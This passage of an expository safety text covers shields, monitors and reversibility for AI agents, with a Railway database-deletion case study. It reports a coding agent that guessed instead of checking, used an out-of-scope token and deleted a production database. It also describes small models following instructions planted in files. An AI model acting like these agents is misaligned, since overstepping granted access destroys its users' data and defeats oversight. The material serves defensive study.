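For a call with two possible outcomes and 4,000 recorded uses, with $R=96$ and $\delta=0.05$, the calculation shifts about 3 percentage points of probability from the better outcome to the worse one. With 100 recorded uses, it shifts about 20 points. If a pair has fewer recorded uses than planned, the calculation allows any distribution over its possible outcomes, so it gives the worst one probability 1.

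The engineer must choose $n$ before looking at the logs. If an agent gives up on a tool after its first misfire, the number of recorded uses depends on their outcomes, and a bound for a sample of fixed size no longer applies. Baheri and Wei therefore keep exactly the first $n$ uses and discard the rest. With this rule, the shield in their grid test forbade 50.5 percent of pairs, compared with 25.5 percent if they could have used every record.

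To build the shield, a computer starts with every action permitted in every state, then removes one action from one state at a time until the bound falls below the limit. It favours removals that reduce the risk most relative to the usefulness lost, which is measured by how often an agent heading for the goal would take the action.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already computed shields for learning agents from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. The closest predecessor, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also learns a range of possible probabilities and gives a guarantee with a chosen level of confidence. Baheri and Wei say it needs a simulator, whereas their own method can use logs from ordinary work.

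### Tests on a grid and a file system

Baheri and Wei first used a seven-by-seven grid with a forbidden block of nine squares in the middle. Moves did not go as intended 16 percent of the time, and a task lasted 16 moves. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could check the certificate exactly. A shield built from 12,000 recorded tasks, with a limit of 0.10, had a certified risk of 0.072, while the true worst-case risk was 0.009. Without a shield, the worst agent was almost certain to enter the block.

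The certificate therefore overstated the risk by a factor of about eight. For the same shield, the certificate fell from 0.189 with 3,000 recorded tasks to 0.023 with 120,000. Baheri and Wei also built 100 shields from separate sets of 2,500 tasks and another 100 from sets of 12,000. For all 200 shields, the true risk was within both the certificate and the limit.

In the file-system test, the agent had to make an authorised change in a protected directory within ten calls. Causing harm took two steps, for example gaining write access before confirmation and then altering something. Baheri and Wei built five shields from logs of 4,000 tasks by a competent scripted agent. That agent never took such a route, so the logs contained no examples of harm. They repeated the test with 200 random seeds, and the competent agent succeeded 99 percent of the time behind each shield.

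| Shield | Certified risk | Adversary's chance of causing harm | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the estimated probabilities | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certified only for the agent in the logs | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids pairs with fewer than ten recorded uses | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Uses Bayesian estimates | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Robust shield | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield that treated its estimates as exact gave unrecorded harms a probability of zero, so it certified zero risk and forbade nothing. It failed against an adversary on every seed. The robust shield withstood the adversary while forbidding only about four of the 96 pairs.

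The robust shield's certified zero depends little on the recorded frequencies. Even with 4,000 recorded uses, permitting a call that could lead directly to harm would have added about 3 percentage points to the certificate, so the shield must have blocked essentially every route to harm that the engineers had listed. The file system therefore tests the strict standard of avoiding harm whatever happens, and only the grid tests the use of estimated probabilities.

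Baheri and Wei then put language models behind the same shield without recalculating it. They used three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each at two settings for randomness. Including the scripted agent, there were seven controllers, and each ran 150 tasks. In 39 of those tasks, a file contained a planted instruction to do something harmful. The table shows the runs with the least randomness.

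| Agent | Unsafe: no shield | With shield | Task success: no shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded tasks. Without the shield, the largest model followed the planted instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked tasks. The middle-sized model usually tried to gain access too early. It did better with the shield because, when the shield blocked that call and the software prompted it again, it often went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

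These models are small and date from 2024, but the guarantee covers any agent in this sandbox, whatever the model's size. Baheri and Wei built the sandbox to fit their assumptions, so the runs are better evidence that agents can stay useful behind a shield than that the assumptions hold elsewhere. Each model also answered with a single tool name, so it had no chance to find an unforeseen use for a tool.

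### Who supplies the list of dangers

The robust shield blocked harms that appeared nowhere in the logs because the engineers had listed them as possible outcomes. If they had left one out, the calculation would have given it a probability of zero, and the guarantee would have failed. The engineers also have to supply the unsafe set, because the logs show only how often the listed outcomes occur.

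The method is practical only if someone can rule out most outcomes of each call in advance. Declaring that any call might lead to any state is safe in principle, but it would make the certificate useless. With 18 possible outcomes (16 combinations of facts, plus harm and a halt) and 4,000 recorded uses, the calculation would give every call about a 5 percent chance of causing harm. One call would use up the whole limit in the file-system test. To permit ten calls, the engineer would need about 400,000 recorded uses of each call.

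The environment must also respond the same way to every agent. A file system does if the recorded facts and actions include everything that matters, but people may not. In the sandbox, the agent had a 50 percent chance of obtaining confirmation each time it read a file. If a person gave the confirmation instead, a more persuasive model might obtain it more often, and the logs from the old model would no longer apply.

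Blocking a call can also change what the agent proposes next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows that, as a result, records of an agent running without a filter may not be enough to determine how well the filter will work. Baheri and Wei's bound avoids this problem for safety because it covers every possible reaction to a block, but it can't be used to predict how many tasks the agent will still complete.

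### If halting is unsafe

The certificate fails when halting can cause harm, as refusing to act did for the moving car, even if all the probabilities are right. Let $H(x)$ be the probability that harm follows a halt in state $x$. Because the shield always permits HALT, the true worst-case risk at $x$ is at least $H(x)$, but the certificate counts the risk of halting as zero. An engineer would then have to find some other action that leads to safety, which means calculating a viability kernel again.

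In a household example from Wang and colleagues, a robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. If it halts on the porch with the stove on, it breaks the rule ten minutes later by doing nothing. The robot can halt safely only after it has returned to the kitchen or switched off the stove remotely.

In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) describes the same problem in chemical plants, where cutting the power abruptly can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so operators must shut the plant down in a set order. A halted software agent can leave behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems in a "safe state", but Perez notes that it does not define the term.

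*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore defines interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions as well as stopping it. Current software rarely offers reversal. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 harnesses and runtimes, the programs that run agents, and found none with a built-in way to compensate for outside effects an agent had caused. Two could undo changes when a later step failed, but only their own internal changes.

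*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, April 2026) relies on the same assumption about halting. It applies Aubin's regulation map, which gives the actions in each state that keep a system viable, to the software that monitors an agent. This monitor may leave its safety thresholds unchanged, tighten them or stop the agent, but it may never loosen them. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the monitor can always keep the system in a viable set, but that set includes every state in which the monitor has stopped the agent. They call the theorem "deliberately weak" because it does not show that the agent can go on working safely.

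Marín and Chaudhary give only worked examples with assumed numbers, not a quantitative evaluation. In one, an agent screens loan applications and gradually begins to reject more people from a minority group. The monitor averages three safety margins into one index and predicts that the index will reach zero after another 1,219 operations. The fairness margin alone would reach zero after about 181, but averaging it with the two healthy margins obscures its decline. Marín and Chaudhary call the estimate conservative, but it overstates the time left, which is the less cautious error. In the example, a separate check on the rejection rates catches the problem in time.

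### Whether the chosen facts are enough

Four facts can replace a transcript only if nothing else in the transcript affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei tested this by checking whether the outcome of a call also depended on the previous state. They found no significant dependence in any of the 160 testable pairs on the grid or the 15 in the file system. When they removed the fact recording confirmation, 4 of the 7 testable pairs showed significant dependence.

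The test can expose a bad set of facts, but passing it does not prove that the set is good. In the file system, it covered only 15 of the 96 pairs, and it cannot check pairs that never appear in the logs, including those that lead to harm. An outcome might also depend on something that happened five calls earlier, which the previous state would not show. Looking further back quickly leaves too little data to test. When Baheri and Wei also took the previous action into account, the grid had no testable pairs left.

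The bound can be adjusted to allow for some hidden dependence. If the rest of the transcript can change the outcome probabilities by at most a distance $\eta$, the bound rises by at most $T\eta/2$. To keep this increase to one percentage point over ten calls, $\eta$ must be at most 0.002. The largest difference in the file-system logs was 0.08, but chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.20, so logs of that size could not confirm that $\eta$ is as small as 0.002. The adjustment also assumes that hidden dependence never produces an outcome missing from the engineers' list.

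The software must also determine each fact correctly. This is easy for a directory or a write permission. But a rule against emailing personal data depends on what a message contains, and Ray points out that only a fallible classifier can judge that. Tuning the classifier to miss fewer violations causes more false alarms, and an attacker may be able to disguise a message so that it passes.

### One interface, one horizon, one notion of harm

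The certificate applies only to a particular set of tools, permissions and facts. It remains valid when the language model changes, but a new tool requires a new list of possible outcomes and new logs. It covers a fixed number of calls, so risk still accumulates from one task to the next. Harm that begins with the last permitted call but appears later counts only if the unsafe set already includes that call. The certificate doesn't cover kinds of harm outside that set.

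Every part of this approach would be harder to apply to an open-ended agent, whose tasks, tools and effects nobody has listed in advance. With 20 true-or-false facts and 30 tools, there could be 31 million pairs of a state and a tool, and recording 4,000 uses of each would take about 126 billion calls. Many of those pairs would never occur, but an engineer would have to know which ones.

A tool that runs any program the agent writes poses a problem that more data would not solve. A single call to it could delete a file, send a message or start another agent. If the engineer lists all those outcomes, the shield has to forbid the tool wherever harm is possible, even when the program is harmless. Leaving some out would mean the certificate no longer covers everything the agent can do. To avoid both problems, the engineer would have to separate safe programs from dangerous ones before they run,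 which is the original problem applied to a single action.

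## The deleted database that came back

The certified shield treats every harmful deletion as permanent, even if someone has a backup. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database. For about two days the company worked as though months of records were permanently lost, and then its hosting provider restored them.

The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud host.

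### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, which is for testing changes before customers see them. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk that holds a service's data.

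The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but anyone who held it could also delete volumes. The agent used one command, `volumeDelete`, to delete the volume of the production database, which customers were using. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, so those seemed to be gone too. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

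Crane wrote on 25 April that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", meaning Friday 24 April. The AI Incident Database gives the same date. Some outlets date it a day late. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. A language model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it. But if this explanation is right, a safety filter that relied on the agent's description of the volume would have let the command through.

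Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's version. It matches Crane's account of the command but disputes Crane's claim that every Railway token gave full access. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which to choose.

Abdelwahab also explained that the data came from off-site "disaster backups", which Railway keeps in case of hardware failures and natural disasters, whether or not a customer has set up any backups. The command had only made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Restoring the database took Railway two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports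 that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

### The same command eleven days earlier

On 13 April, another Railway customer had two volumes attached in the same place, which kept a database from starting. The customer used `volumeDelete` to remove one of them but deleted the wrong one. In antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), the customer asked whether Railway had a copy from any time before the deletion. A Railway employee replied that the command deletes a volume immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made through Railway's website.

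| Deletion | What the customer could do alone | What Railway did |
|---|---|---|
| Through the website, since August 2025 | undo it within 48 hours | kept the data for 48 hours |
| `volumeDelete`, 13 April 2026 | ask Railway for a copy | replied that the deletion was permanent |
| `volumeDelete`, 24 April 2026 | go back to a three-month-old copy | restored the data from off-site copies |
| `volumeDelete`, since about 1 May 2026 | undo it within 48 hours | keeps the data for 48 hours |

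If Railway kept off-site copies for every customer, as Abdelwahab wrote, it may have had one of the volume deleted on 13 April. The employee may not have known about these copies, Railway may have reserved them for disasters, or that volume may have had no usable copy. About a month earlier, another employee had told a customer in *Data recovery request for project talented-blessing* (2026) that Railway kept no automatic snapshots or backups of volumes beyond the 48-hour window. Crane's complaint spread widely on social media, while the other customer's was one thread on a support forum. Nobody has shown that the publicity led Railway to restore Crane's data, but a customer could not have predicted from Railway's answers which deletions it would reverse.

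### Irreversible for whom, and when

PocketOS entered the failure set on Friday afternoon, because the rental firms could no longer look up their customers. Whether it also entered the unrecoverable region depends on whose actions count. Let $C$ be the states in which PocketOS has its records back and can keep them, $P$ the actions open to PocketOS and $R$ those open to Railway. Extra actions can never shrink a capture basin, so

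$$\mathrm{Capt}_{P}(C)\subseteq \mathrm{Capt}_{P\cup R}(C).$$

From Friday until the recovery, PocketOS was in the larger set but not the smaller one, because it could return to lasting safety only if Railway acted. The phosphorus lake's collapse similarly became reversible once dredging was permitted, though the lake's manager could decide to dredge, while Crane had to ask Railway for help.

Crane also didn't know that the off-site copies existed. The data was recoverable the whole time, but nobody at PocketOS could act on that on Saturday, so the firms rebuilt their bookings by hand. PocketOS was like the gridworld agent that had a way home but didn't know which path it was.

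An engineer classifying `volumeDelete` on 23 April would have marked it as irreversible, because Railway's documentation called the deletion permanent and an employee had just repeated this to a customer. PocketOS's data turned out to be recoverable, but the label would still have been the right basis for deciding what an agent may do, because a needless block does far less harm than a lost database. An agent should therefore count a loss as recoverable only if someone has checked that a copy exists and that the person responsible can restore it.

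The recovery brought back the records, but not the day spent on emergency work or any rental that fell through in the meantime. By the measure Martin used for the lake, the loss from the deletion was above zero but finite, though it would have been infinite if the reply had been the one the other customer received on 13 April.

### A television season without a working backup

The broadcaster TV4 was less lucky in October 2026. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Örn's summary, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026), many hundreds of days of work were lost. TV4 at first confirmed only a technical breakdown.

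*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, so the case is not good evidence about AI agents. It is better evidence about backups, because TV4's programme director said that the backup had failed and the edit could not be restored. The raw footage survived, and editors are cutting the season again. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) gives the original premiere date as 22 November, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027.

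Whether this loss was irreversible depends on the target. The original edit was permanently lost, but a finished season ready to broadcast was still recoverable, though that meant hundreds of days' work and a missed premiere. If the raw footage had been on the same server and disappeared too, no amount of editing would have brought the season back.

### Five levels of reversibility

Several researchers have tried to settle such questions in advance by labelling each action an agent can take. In *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi propose a five-level scheme called Reversibility Classes. They used AI assistance to draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that connect agents to outside software.

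| Level | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools with this label |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | nothing outside the agent changes | act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | the agent can put back exactly what was there | act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | ask, or stay within an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time | 39 |
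| R4, irreversible | nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it | never act alone | 115 |

An unknown tool counts as R4. If a call has several effects, the most serious one decides its level.

For R1, the scheme requires that a complete record of the earlier state exists, that whoever the agent acts for can restore that state without anyone else's help, and that nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. Off-site copies of PocketOS's data existed, but only Railway could restore the data from them, so by these criteria the deletion was R3. A customer who believed the reply of 13 April would have rated the same command R4. With the 48-hour undo, the data alone might qualify for R1, but the call would still be R3 because the scheme puts changes to a service's availability there.

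So the label depends on both the command and the arrangements around it. Waghmare and Sufi found the same in small tests. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tried, but not in Safari. They had labelled the `git_commit` tool, which records changes to a program's files, as R1. Its documented undo worked in ordinary cases, but undoing a commit that completed a merge of two versions lost the markers of the unfinished merge.

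There is little evidence that people would agree on the labels. Sufi alone reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. An AI system proposed 139 of those ratings, which Sufi approved in batches. Only 75 of the 148 ratings matched the draft labels, while 67 were more severe and six were milder. Agreement was lowest for R1, where Sufi kept the original label for one tool out of 31. Mistakes matter most at R1 because an agent may change things at that level without asking. A review by one coauthor with AI suggestions can't show whether the labels or the ratings were wrong, and Waghmare and Sufi don't claim that it does.

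### Restoring a file can destroy later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested what happens if someone else changes a file before the agent's edit is undone. They saved a copy of the file, had a program make the agent's edit, added a colleague's later edit and then restored the saved copy. This erased the colleague's work in all eight tests with a later edit.

Two methods were more careful and did better. One restored the saved copy only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, so it restored nothing in all eight tests and left the colleague's work intact. The other, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in different paragraphs, but left the file for a person to sort out when they were on the same line.

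The same thing happened with a database. The program created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the program deleted the table to undo its own action. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, but the colleague's row was gone.

Each of these erasures fully passes the returnability test from the gridworld section, because the agent got back to its starting state. But the starting state is the wrong target. A recovered file should lack the agent's error and contain everything that people have legitimately added since. The longer an undo comes after the action, the more that file is likely to differ from the one the agent started with. PocketOS's customers added bookings while working from the old copy, so replacing that copy with Friday's database would have deleted those bookings.

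### What no copy can restore

Copies protect against losing information, but not against the harm of someone learning it. If an agent emails a customer list to a stranger, the company still has the list, but deleting the message from the server doesn't make the stranger forget it. The scheme therefore puts the intended delivery of content to outsiders at R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message, and a company can't lower that level by keeping a backup.

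An action that only reads data can lead to such a disclosure. Once an agent has read data in a session, Waghmare and Sufi's software treats as R4 any later call that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. In 29 runs, they could connect a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have stopped to ask before all 29 of those actions, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have stopped before 18.

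All 11 extra cases came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the added caution raised the number of approval requests from 1,895 to 1,904. The runs were recordings, so they don't show what the agent or the user would have done after each request.

### Looking for a way back before acting

Labels have to cover each tool in advance. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a program that searches for a sequence of steps that would undo a proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none. The search relies on a manually written list of how the tools relate. One tool may reverse another exactly, reverse it only under certain conditions, or compensate for it at some loss. The list also marks tools that use something up or have effects outside the system, and these tools get a score of zero.

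Each undo step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1. The score of a whole sequence $\pi$ is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u).$$

The program blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. Because the score is a minimum, one irreversible step is enough to block a sequence, which seems right. But a minimum doesn't add up small losses, so ten bookings that each carry a cancellation fee score the same as one. Martin's cost for the lake would have counted every fee.

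Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. The smaller models improved with the airline, where Qwen3-8B went from 0.35 to 0.46, but the stronger ones often got worse. In the shop, gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The actions POLAR blocked most often there included returns and exchanges, which are hard to reverse but often what the customer wants.

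The gains may not come from the search. In a separate test with the airline, Kang and colleagues removed every kind of undo step the airline's tools had, so POLAR blocked nearly all changes. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. They concede that they haven't shown a benefit over blanket refusal, and that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm. POLAR also never runs the undo sequence. For PocketOS, POLAR would have depended on whether the person who wrote the list knew about Railway's off-site copies.

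### Moving the boundary

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) starts from a different problem, a user who changes their mind while the agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes. The paper uses "idempotent" for actions that change nothing outside the agent. Reversible actions have an exact inverse, and compensable ones can be made good with some loss, such as a fee for cancelling a ticket. Irreversible actions can't be made good with an acceptable loss, and one of the paper's examples is "deleted unique data without backup".

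If an action in the compensable class conflicts with the user's new wishes, no planner can avoid the work of putting it right. If the action is irreversible, no planner can satisfy the new wishes in full. Both results follow directly from the definitions of the classes, but Zhai and colleagues draw a useful conclusion from them. A better model or prompt can't reduce either problem once the agent has acted, but people can by changing the tools. They can add ways to compensate, make actions reversible by default, or delay irreversible steps.

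Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) on 1 May that volumes deleted with the command would stay recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab described the general aim as keeping the point of no return "as far away from a single click as possible". The change delays entry into the unrecoverable region, but a deletion still takes the data away from whoever is using it. The state now has to include $h$, the hours since the deletion, just as it had to include the date in the climate problem. A customer can recover the data without help as long as $h<48$.

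A safety filter guards an existing boundary, so it has to recognise a dangerous command before the agent issues it. The delay moves the boundary by keeping a deletion reversible for a time, and it works even if the agent and the user believe the command is harmless and the filter classifies it as safe. However, someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. If a mistaken deletion happens at five on Friday afternoon and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, 64 hours have passed and it is too late to recover the data.

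Separate copies can cover some of the mistakes that people notice too late. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance each year of deleting its database by mistake, that people overlook one such mistake in 20 until the window has closed, and that the separate copy fails one time in 50. If these failures are independent, the yearly chance of permanent loss is

$$0.01\times 0.05\times 0.02=0.00001,$$

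or 1 in 100,000. A copy inside the deleted volume adds no protection after the window closes, because it disappears with the original. Separate copies lose most of their value too if the agent's credential lets it delete them as well.

Railway made one command reversible, but customers can still lose data in other ways. In May a customer replaced a volume and asked for the old data back. The reply, in muckenhammer-create's *Production Data Loss* (2026), was that the recovery window covers deleted volumes but not wiped ones. In September another customer found empty tables in an intact volume. According to *Volume data loss*, an automated reply said that no snapshots were available to restore them. An agent that can't permanently delete a database may still be able to empty it, so an engineer has to check every command that can destroy the data.

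Delays and copies also have drawbacks. The host must pay to store deleted data, and a company that needs to destroy leaked passwords or a former customer's records may not want them kept for another 48 hours. Each extra copy is also another place data can leak from. A designer can hold outgoing mail for ten minutes so that a person can cancel it. But once a stranger has read a message, neither a longer delay nor another copy helps, so the system still needs a way to stop the wrong message before it goes out.

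## Groups that share a threshold

PocketOS got its database back only because another company restored it. Other people's actions can also determine whether a state is safe. Several farms drain into the same lake, all countries emit CO₂ into the same air, and competing AI developers may share risks similarly. An agent in such a system controls only part of what happens next, so it can't work out its forbidden region without assuming something about what the others will do.

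### Guaranteed and cooperative kernels

Suppose a second person on the river above the waterfall can push the boat one position at each step, in addition to the current.

| What the second person does | Kernel | Safe actions at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes the boat down by 1 (a rival) | {4, 5} | none |
| Nothing | {3, 4, 5} | rowing up |
| Pushes the boat up by 1 (a helper) | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | all three |

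A ban on unviable states therefore excludes position 3 only if there is a rival, although the position is the same with or without one.

If $v$ stands for the others' actions, the next state is $f(x,u,v)$. The guaranteed kernel $G$ contains the states from which one policy avoids failure whatever the others do. It is the largest set of acceptable states in which

$$\text{for every } x\in G \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,v)\in G \text{ for all } v.$$

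This is the strict standard from the first section, with people in place of gusts. The cooperative kernel $C$ contains the states from which some joint policy avoids failure:

$$\text{for every } x\in C \text{ there are } u \text{ and } v \text{ such that } f(x,u,v)\in C.$$

Repeated deletion finds both sets. If the second person can push the boat up, push it down or do nothing, the guaranteed kernel is {4, 5} and the cooperative kernel is {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}. For any fixed policy the second person follows, the true kernel contains the guaranteed kernel and lies within the cooperative kernel.

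Each set can mislead an agent. If the rival can push the boat down by 2, the guaranteed kernel is empty, because even a boat that starts at position 5 and is rowed hard drops to 4, then 3, then 1. A ban based on this kernel would forbid every state, including position 5, where the boat may be safe because the rival never pushes that hard.

The cooperative kernel errs in the other direction. It includes position 2, where the rower and the helper together can only hold the boat in place. If the helper misses a step, the boat drops to position 1, where they can again only hold it. A second missed step, however much later, sends it over the fall. If the helper misses 1 percent of steps, a boat at position 2 has about a 26 percent chance of being lost within 100 steps.

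### Who moves first

In the definition of the guaranteed kernel, the agent chooses $u$ before it knows the others' move $v$. If it could see $v$ first, it would need only a good reply to each possible $v$, so the set of safe states would be at least as large, and sometimes larger.

When two rowboats meet head-on in a narrow channel, each rower must pull to their own left or right. They pass if both pull left or both pull right, and collide otherwise. If they choose simultaneously and without a signal, neither rower has a choice that is safe whatever the other does, so the state is outside the guaranteed kernel. A rower who sees the other boat turn first can always avoid it. Moving last is the only protection against someone who wants a collision, but if the other rower also wants to pass, turning early and visibly works just as well.

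Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games in the 1950s to study such contests in continuous time, such as a missile chasing an aircraft. When the players' efforts add up, as rowing and pushing do, the advantage of seeing the other's latest move shrinks as the steps get shorter and vanishes in continuous time. The advantage can remain when one player's action changes the effect of the other's. Software agents act in separate steps and often check a situation some time before acting on it, so the order in which they act matters even when their effects add up.

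The order can also decide who bears the cost of safety. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) analyses a game with six players who have €40 each. Unless they pay a total of €120, each has a 90 percent chance of losing whatever they have left. If all six sign a treaty, each pays €20 and keeps €20. If one stays out and the other five commit first to a total of €84, the five keep €23.20 each. The outsider can then do no better than pay the missing €36 and keep €4, so nobody gains by staying out.

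This result depends on the treaty's members moving first. Barrett justifies that assumption by the legal principle that treaties bind those who sign them. If the outsider could commit first to paying nothing, the other five would do best to pay €24 each, and the outsider would keep all €40.

### A committee that disagrees about its lake

Alvarez and colleagues apply the guaranteed kernel to a committee that manages a lake. The members agree on the acceptable set, which caps phosphorus and allows enough inputs for farming to continue. But they disagree about the rates in the basic lake model, so each has a different kernel.

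Alvarez and colleagues show that a group cannot always compromise by staying in the states that every member considers safe. In their example, a mayor and a farmers' representative both accept a certain state, which lies on the edge of the mayor's kernel. According to the mayor's model, the farmers must cut inputs as fast as possible, and the lake will then move along that edge. But the edge soon leaves the farmers' kernel, so the only path the mayor considers safe leads to states that the farmers' representative considers doomed.

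The guaranteed kernel avoids this by treating the disagreement as a disturbance. The uncertain rates can take any value within the range of the members' beliefs and change at any moment. Every state in the resulting set has an action that all members accept and that keeps the lake in the set under each member's model.

Alvarez and colleagues computed this set for Lake Bourget in France, with an imagined committee of four. One member trusts the published estimates, one doubts how abruptly recycling sets in, one doubts how fast the lake loses phosphorus, and one uses a different formula for recycling. With a ceiling of 15 micrograms of phosphorus per litre, the guaranteed kernel contained some states. The researchers had assumed that recycling reaches half its maximum at a phosphorus level of 26.9. When they let that level lie anywhere between 26 and 27, no safe states remained.

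The empty kernel means that no permitted policy works for every combination of values in the ranges, including combinations that nobody believes in, so it does not show that the lake is doomed. If one member expects slow loss with weak recycling and another expects fast loss with strong recycling, the method also guards against slow loss with strong recycling. The committee could measure the uncertain number more precisely, permit faster cuts or raise the ceiling.

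In this study the "others" are rival beliefs, but the mathematics would be the same if the range came from what another user of the lake might do. Alvarez and colleagues also cite an analysis of two fishing fleets that share a stock. States that are safe for each fleet separately are safe for both only if the fleets change their fishing effort at the same time when necessary. If one fleet waits for the other to cut back first, they can lose a stock that the analysis classed as safe.

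### When one member of the group can die

In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) study organisms that stay alive only while certain variables remain within limits. When an organism crosses a limit, it dies, and the model continues without its variables. The method divides the starting states into regions whose states all lead to the same outcome. McShaffrey and Beer computed complete maps for a network inside a cell, a whole cell that behaves in an environment, and two coupled cell networks.

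These organisms follow fixed equations and make no choices, so the maps show which of them will survive but not whether a better policy would have saved the others. Every state from which all members survive is in the cooperative kernel, but these states may not cover the whole guaranteed kernel, because a fixed behaviour can be a bad one. For example, a rower who always rows down is lost even from position 5.

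Two agents have four possible outcomes, since both, either or neither may survive. Whoever defines the acceptable set for a group must decide whose survival it requires. One member's death can also move the boundary for the rest. If the helper on the river goes over the fall, the rower's kernel shrinks from {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} to {3, 4, 5}, and a boat at position 2 is doomed even though it hasn't moved. So the rower's state must include the helper's condition.

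### Experiments with a shared threshold

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested how often real groups reach safety when they could, using 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for a common pool. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the pool held fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A separate €20 fund ensured that nobody ended up owing money.

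If everyone gave 15 chips, each student finished with €12.50, not counting the fund. If nobody gave any, each finished €4 in debt to the fund. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, neither of which was binding. In some groups, a computerised wheel set the loss, the threshold or both after everyone had chosen. Ten groups played each version.

| What the students did not know | Average number of chips in the pool | Groups that avoided the loss |
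|---|---|---|
| Nothing (threshold 150, loss €15) | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss, between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold, between 100 and 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

All 40 groups began in the cooperative kernel, because ten people with 20 chips each could supply the 200 needed in the worst case. No student began in the guaranteed kernel, because nobody could supply even 100 chips alone. Any eight members could have reached a threshold of 150 without the other two, but when the threshold could be as high as 200, every member had to give every chip for the group to be completely safe.

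Two groups failed when the threshold and loss were both known, each because one member gave far less than they had pledged. Broken pledges were normal when the threshold was unknown. When students knew the loss but not the threshold, 82 percent gave less than they had pledged, and the pools held about half the amount pledged.

### Why an unknown threshold is worse than an unknown loss

When the threshold is 150 and the pool holds 149 chips, giving one more chip costs €1 and saves the giver €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly changes this, because the last chip prevents the whole loss whether it turns out to be €10 or €20.

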